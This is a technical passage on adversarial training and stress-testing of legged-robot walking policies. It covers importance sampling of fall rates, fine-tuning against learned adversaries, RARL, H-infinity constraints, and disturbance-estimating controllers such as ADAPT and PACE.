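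Importance sampling can shorten the test. The tester draws more pushes from the region that seems dangerous, then weights each fall in proportion to how often a random test would have produced that push. Suppose the tester suspects a fifth of the gait cycle, a quarter of the directions and the strongest quarter of pushes, and this region contains the example window. The region covers 1.25 percent of all random pushes, and 2.2 percent of the pushes within it hit the window. A thousand pushes there produce about 22 falls, and multiplying the fall rate by 0.0125 gives the correct average of 0.028 percent.

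Uesato and colleagues used this method with their fall predictor to estimate the humanoid's fall rate to within a factor of three in 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The estimate is correct only if the tester also tries some pushes in every other region, because it leaves out falls in regions that are never tested.

Risk estimation requires a sample that covers every way the robot can fall, whereas failure search ends as soon as the robot fails once. Someone who wants to knock the robot over needs only one way to do it, so for deliberate pushes the worst case matters more than the average.

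Most attackers would fall somewhere between random and perfect. For the example window, the chance of success depends on how much of the push they control:

| What the attacker chooses | Chance of a fall per push |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 3,600 |
| Size | 1 in 360 |
| Size and direction | 1 in 20 |
| Size, direction and moment | certain |

In this example, choosing the moment of a push multiplies the chance of success by 20, while choosing its size and direction together multiplies it by 180. This is another reason an adversary's success alone is weak evidence that it times its pushes.

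Repeated pushes can also replace timing. Someone who knows nothing about gait phase but shoves the robot hard from the right side at 20 random moments, letting it recover each time, has a 64 percent chance of making it fall. A success rate averaged over all push directions and sizes would badly understate this danger.

An attacker with a copy of the policy and a simulator can also search for weaknesses in private and at no risk, then try the result on any robot that runs the policy. These robots share the same weaknesses, apart from differences in hardware.

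## Retraining against timed disturbances

Engineers can use the pushes that topple a robot as training data. Retraining can shift a weakness to another gait phase or push direction, so to close a vulnerable window it has to raise the fall threshold there without lowering the threshold elsewhere below the old minimum.

In the pendulum model, retraining against pushes in one direction could weaken the robot against pushes in the other. The example robot can move its landing foot 25 cm to either side of its usual spot, and it survives sideways pushes of up to 7.3 N·s at the start of a step. Suppose it trains only on pushes to the left and learns to land 5 cm farther to the right in ordinary walking. It then has 30 cm of room for a step to the left and 20 cm for a step to the right. The largest push it survives rises to 8.8 N·s to the left but falls to 5.9 N·s to the right. A test that repeats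 the training pushes would show only the improvement. Finding the new weakness requires a sweep over all phases and directions, or an adversary trained from scratch against the retrained policy.

### Fine-tuning on a learned adversary

Shi and colleagues repaired the Miki policy by continuing to train it and its critic from their existing weights with the same reward. The only change was that the robot faced the learned adversary instead of random disturbances 5 percent of the time. This adversary could alter the commands and tilt readings and apply forces to the feet.

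They kept the share of adversarial kicks small because the adversary topples robots so easily that a larger share can make the policy overly cautious. The example window from the previous section shows why a small share can be enough. Random kicks hit that window about once in 3,600 tries, so closing it would add only about 0.07 points to a return of 250. If 5 percent of the kicks come from an adversary that always hits the window, closing it is worth up to 0.05 × 260 = 13 points, or about 180 times as much.

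If every kick came from the adversary, a policy could gain up to 260 points by avoiding the falls. A policy that gave up half of its walking reward to stay upright would therefore score better than one that walked well and fell. If only 5 percent of kicks came from the adversary, the policy would lose the same 125 points of walking reward to gain at most 13, so training favors a repair that barely affects ordinary walking.

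The measurements on the Miki policy fit this reasoning. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, fine-tuning changed average joint torque by −1.76 to +0.42 N·m. The average error in following the commanded speed grew by at most 0.008 m/s.

Shi and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. The original policy had fallen with tilt errors of up to 3 degrees. The repaired one stayed up at every error limit they tried between 0.1 and 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot, which the operator also pushed by hand. It was also steadier on a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance.

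This is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can remove a weakness rather than just hide it. However, it covers only the kinds of disturbance in the original attack, and an attack can also fail because the search was poor. The operator's pushes were not controlled for size or timing, so the test provides little evidence about pushes on the body at particular moments of a step.

### Repairs that leave the other side open

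Two experiments on simpler policies show that retraining can leave some weaknesses in place. In the first, Shi and colleagues let an adversary push a robot running the blind policy forward, backward or to one side, and fine-tuned the policy on those attacks. They then trained a new adversary that could push to both sides. It toppled the retrained robot, mostly with pushes toward the side that the first adversary could not use.

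The other experiment used the policy that had trained without sideways pushes. The adversary could push either way but settled on pushes to the left. Fine-tuning made the robot more robust against those, but a second adversary then toppled it with pushes to the right. After a second round of fine-tuning, the robot resisted pushes from both sides better than before.

Fine-tuning probably exposed the rightward weakness rather than creating it, because the original training had included no pushes to either side. The researchers judged the final policy by the smallest constant force that made it fall, and they did not report training a third adversary against it. A constant force is not timed to the gait cycle, so this test could not have revealed whether the policy was still vulnerable to pushes during a particular part of the cycle.

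The same could happen with timing. If an adversary settles on one weak moment in the gait cycle, retraining on its pushes would leave the robot vulnerable at any other weak moment.

Mirrored weaknesses are easier to repair. A humanoid that falls to a leftward push while its right foot swings will often fall to a rightward push half a cycle later, while its left foot swings. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalizes the policy when mirrored observations don't lead to mirrored joint targets, so what the policy learns about one push should carry over to the other. The term does not help with vulnerabilities at unrelated phases of the gait cycle.

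Even after fine-tuning, the policy that had trained on random forces still fell to a fresh adversary, though only at a higher force limit.

### Training the policy and the adversary together

Fine-tuning fixes the policy weaknesses found by one adversary at a time. In joint training, the policy and the adversary both keep learning, so the adversary can search for new weaknesses as the policy fixes old ones. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced a well-known version, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in 2017. The two networks play a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the policy loses, and they take turns learning while the other stays fixed.

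The method can be unstable because the adversary may learn faster than the policy and produce forces so strong that the policy has little chance to improve (Lee and Lee, 2026, *Taming the Adversary*).

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* addresses this by limiting the harm to the robot in proportion to the force that causes it. The name comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that judges a controller by the worst ratio of error to disturbance. The cost C is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually receives, mostly for following the commanded velocity. With F as the adversary's force, the policy has to satisfy

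Σ E[C(s_t) − η · ‖F(s_t)‖] < 0

where η is the cost allowed per newton and the sum runs over all time steps. If η were 0.01, a 50 N push could cost the robot 0.5 points per step. The velocity rewards for the quadruped add up to at most 1.5 points per step.

A robot is still recovering for some time after a push ends. The force is then zero, so applying the rule at every step would allow the robot no cost at all. The training code therefore uses a looser condition, which has to hold on average:

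C(s_t) < η · ‖F(s_t)‖ + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

V is the future cost that a critic network estimates from a given state. A robot may exceed its allowance as long as it moves to a state with a lower V, for instance by taking a big step that restores its balance. When the policy violates the condition, the algorithm gives the condition more weight in the next update.

The proof offers less protection against short windows than the name suggests. Control theory bounds the ratio for every possible disturbance, but here the policy trains only against the forces its adversary produces. The condition is also an average, so small losses elsewhere can offset a large loss in a short window. After each round, the algorithm moves η toward the ratio the policy has just achieved, so η is not a fixed standard.

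The adversary's reward is C − η‖F‖, so extra force increases the reward only if each added newton raises the robot's cost C by more than η. This should favor pushing when the robot is vulnerable. However, the published update rule scores each force by the cost at the same control step, and the paper describes the adversary's task as a one-step decision problem. A push late in swing may cause a fall several tenths of a second later, after ten or more control steps. The adversary gets no direct credit for that fall, so training does little to teach it the timing that leads to it.

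### Results of the H-infinity method

The researchers trained four policies for a Unitree Aliengo quadruped, with and without the learned adversary and with and without the constraint. All of them faced forces of up to 100 N. The policies without an adversary received random forces that grew stronger during training, because training collapsed when random forces could reach 100 N from the start.

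The policy trained with an adversary but no constraint failed almost immediately, even under random forces. Under continuous random forces of up to 100 N, the full method did at least as well as the policy trained on random forces. It also followed commands more accurately after sudden 150 N pushes in random directions, especially on stairs and uneven ground. Those pushes lasted 0.5 s, longer than a typical trotting step, so they can't isolate a short part of the gait cycle when the robot is more vulnerable.

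The researchers also froze all four policies and trained a new adversary against each for 500 rounds, a tenth of the policy's own training time. The policy trained with the full method withstood many attacks on three kinds of terrain, while the other three failed at the first. Its advantage was clearest on slopes and uneven blocks.

This comparison is good evidence that joint training removes weaknesses that training with random forces does not. The constraint alone is not enough, since the policy trained with the constraint and random forces also failed. But the new adversaries used the same step-by-step scoring, which rewards disrupted walking more than falls. An adversary with the fall-seeking reward of Shi and colleagues might have done more damage to the winning policy. The paper also does not report when in the gait cycle the attacks came.

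In a harder task, a quadruped walked on its hind legs after training with forces of up to 50 N. The researchers tested it in 20-second trials, applying forces of 100 to 150 N for 0.2 s every 5 s. The policy trained with the adversary fell much less often than one trained with random forces.

### Adversaries that grow too strong

Lee and Lee propose another way to restrain the adversary. Its score is the discounted sum of the robot's costs divided by the discounted sum of the squared forces. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The policy still learns simply to reduce its cost.

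In principle, this ratio also favors well-timed pushes. If a 0.05 s push late in a step and a 0.4 s push of the same force cause equally severe falls, the short push scores about eight times as high because its summed squared force is an eighth as large. A plain zero-sum objective would score the two pushes equally.

Lee and Lee tested the method on pendulums balanced on a moving cart, not on a legged robot. They trained 20 copies of each policy with different random seeds. On a two-link pendulum, forces of up to 5 units acted during training. The table gives results under constant sideways forces, with lower costs being better:

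| Constant force in the test | Cost, ratio method | Cost, RARL | Falls, ratio method | Falls, all other main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 8% | 54–100% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | 78% | 87–100% |

When no force was applied, the ratio method had a cost of 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost of a policy trained without disturbances. Here adversarial training improved ordinary performance as well as robustness.

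On the easier single pendulum, however, the ratio method had a cost of 1.91 with no force, compared with 0.61 for training without disturbances and 0.59 for RARL. It also did worse than both under the strongest force, although the differences from the best method were small enough to be due to chance. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most in tasks where an unrestrained one would cause falls the robot can't recover from.

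Walking seems closer to the two-link case, since a fall also ends the robot's episode. But the researchers removed the adversaries before testing and did not train new ones, so even the good result does not show how the policies would handle a disturbance chosen to exploit them. They acknowledge that the constant-force test is not a worst-case evaluation.

### Constant and selective attacks on humanoids

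Zhang and colleagues trained humanoid policies against each of their two adversaries, a constant one that disturbs the robot at every step and a critical attack policy that disturbs it selectively. As in RARL, the adversary and the walking policy take turns learning.

The constant adversary was the stronger attacker, but training against it produced worse policies. A robot attacked at every step never trains on ordinary walking, so it learns to walk defensively all the time. Zhang and colleagues measured each policy's reward at four levels of disturbance strength. As the level rose, the policies trained under constant attack lost more reward than those trained under selective attack. In tests with no disturbance, the constant-attack policies lost even more reward than policies trained with domain randomization.

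In the whole-body imitation task, training worked best when the adversary's penalty was about 0.1 per attack. With a lower penalty, the adversary attacked too indiscriminately. With a higher one, attacks became so rare that the policy learned little from them.

In simulation, training with selective attack raised the success rate against the learned attack to 95.7 percent, from zero with domain randomization, so the policy learned to handle the kind of attack it trained on. Under random disturbances, the rate rose from 94.4 to 97.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues do not report training an adversary from scratch against the finished policy, so some other attack might still work.

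They also tested the walking policies on a real Unitree G1, with 20 trials on each kind of terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with domain randomization | Trained with selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

On the stairs, the robot succeeded 9 times out of 20 with the first policy and 17 times out of 20 with the second. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 2 percent of the time. On grass, the difference was only three trials and could easily be chance, but the second policy did better on all five surfaces. Over all terrains, successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100.

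The improvement came largely from fewer trips and slips. The policy trained with domain randomization often tripped on thin ridges between sections of terrain, which the robot's height map could not detect. Trips depend on where the foot is in its swing, so a policy that handles them better may also recover better at some gait phases. A simpler explanation is that the adversary falsified the terrain heights during training, so the policy trained against it learned to rely on them less. The trials involved no pushes, so the improvement on stairs is not evidence that the robot became harder to push over.

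Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, used a similar alternating scheme on TopA, a 20 kg two-legged robot. The policy trained alone for 1,000 rounds, then the adversary and the policy took turns learning for 200 rounds each, five times. As in the work of Shi and colleagues, the adversary altered the commands and the measured direction of gravity, and pushed on the feet.

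In simulation, the researchers then applied constant forces of up to 30 N along each axis to the torso and recorded how long the robot stayed up, for up to 10 s. The average time rose from 8.48 s to 9.71 s. In a separate test with random changes to the commands, successful runs at the strongest setting rose from 12 to 73 out of 100. Repeated training thus helped against forms of disturbance that the adversary had not used. The paper does not appear to include an attack on the final policy.

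### Policies that estimate the push

Some recent policies receive an estimate of the force acting on the robot, so they do not have to infer a push from its effects on joint angles and tilt. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) computes this estimate with a physics model that predicts how the robot's momentum should change under gravity and its own motor torques. It attributes any difference between the predicted and measured change to an outside disturbance and passes the result to the policy.

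The estimate approaches the true force gradually:

rate of change of estimate = K · (true force − estimate)

A large K gives a quick estimate but amplifies sensor noise. On the real Unitree G1, Lyu and colleagues set K to 3 per second, so the estimate catches up with about 63 percent of a sudden change in a third of a second. They then smooth the estimate further with a filter that removes variations faster than about once per second.

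*PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate on a small quadruped, the DeepRobotics Lite3. The controller subtracts the estimated disturbance from the motor torques and also gives the estimate to the policy. K is 1 per second.

These settings are slow compared with a step. The table shows how much of a steady push each estimate would register by touchdown, calculated for an ideal sensor and a push that lasts until the foot lands:

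| Push starts before touchdown | Estimate in *ADAPT*, with its filter | Estimate in *PACE* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 36% | 33% |
| 0.3 s | 21% | 26% |
| 0.2 s | 9% | 18% |
| 0.1 s | 1.5% | 10% |

Late in swing, when the foot has the least time to change course, the estimate contains almost no information about the push. In *ADAPT*, the estimate for a 100 N push lasting 0.05 s would peak at only about 8 N, roughly 0.4 s later, when the foot has already landed.

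The policy still has its other readings, which include the body's velocity in *ADAPT*, so it can respond to a late push at the next control step. The estimate adds little at that moment. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay for sudden pushes and foot impacts and note that it can make the policy somewhat conservative.

Han and colleagues argue that the estimate can ignore fast disturbances because the robot's inertia filters them out. This holds for a force that alternates quickly, since its impulses cancel, but not for a single short push, whose full impulse changes the body's speed however briefly the push lasts.

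Delay in the force estimate could also create a new weakness. In *ADAPT*, 0.4 s after a long, steady push ends, the estimate would still be about 64 percent of the old force, and the policy might keep the robot leaning against a push that has stopped. An adversary could push steadily and then reverse direction, so that the robot's response adds to the new push. Neither paper appears to test this with a learned adversary.

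The published tests show a clear benefit against longer pushes. In simulation, *ADAPT* followed its commanded speed more closely and drifted less under steady torso forces of up to 60 N, 50 percent stronger than any in its training. In *PACE*, the simulated quadruped recovered from an 80 N sideways push 65 to 76 percent faster than two other learned controllers. That push lasted 0.48 s and started 1.2 s into the run for every controller. The controllers may have been at different points in their gait at that moment, which could explain part of the difference.

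Some estimates are faster. Han and colleagues calculate the contact force under each foot separately, from joint torques and body motion. In their example, the calculated force registers a touchdown within 3 milliseconds and a liftoff within 9. A policy with such a signal would have precise information about its gait phase, which might help it respond correctly to a late push.

### Training with pushes at chosen phases

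None of the retraining work described here appears to concentrate pushes in particular parts of the gait cycle. The learned adversaries could have done so on their own, but their training data are not sorted by phase, so this can't be checked. The closest case is Park and colleagues' simulated walker, which received few late pushes in training and handled them worst. Late pushes are also physically harder to survive, so the experiment does not show how much the lack of practice contributed.

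Concentrating pushes is easy in a simulator, where the time of each footfall is available. Training code could start a timer at touchdown and apply the kick after a delay chosen to favor the weak phase, instead of kicking the robot at fixed intervals. If half of all kicks matched the example window in phase and direction but had random sizes, a tenth of that half, or 5 percent of all kicks, would be strong enough to hit the window. The earlier example with an adversary gave the same share, but this method doesn't require training one.

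Retraining against timed pushes only works for windows that a sweep has already located. It also halves the number of kicks at other phases and directions, so the robot could become less resistant to those. Repeating the sweep after training would show whether the lowest threshold had risen or only moved to a different phase. A new adversary could then search for harmful sequences of pushes.

Training cannot remove all weakness to pushes late in a step, because the foot has too little time to change course. Retraining can teach a policy to recover with a second step instead. If the policy already does this, and uses its ankles and step timing as well as its motors allow, it can survive stronger late pushes only by changing how it walks all the time, for example by walking more slowly.
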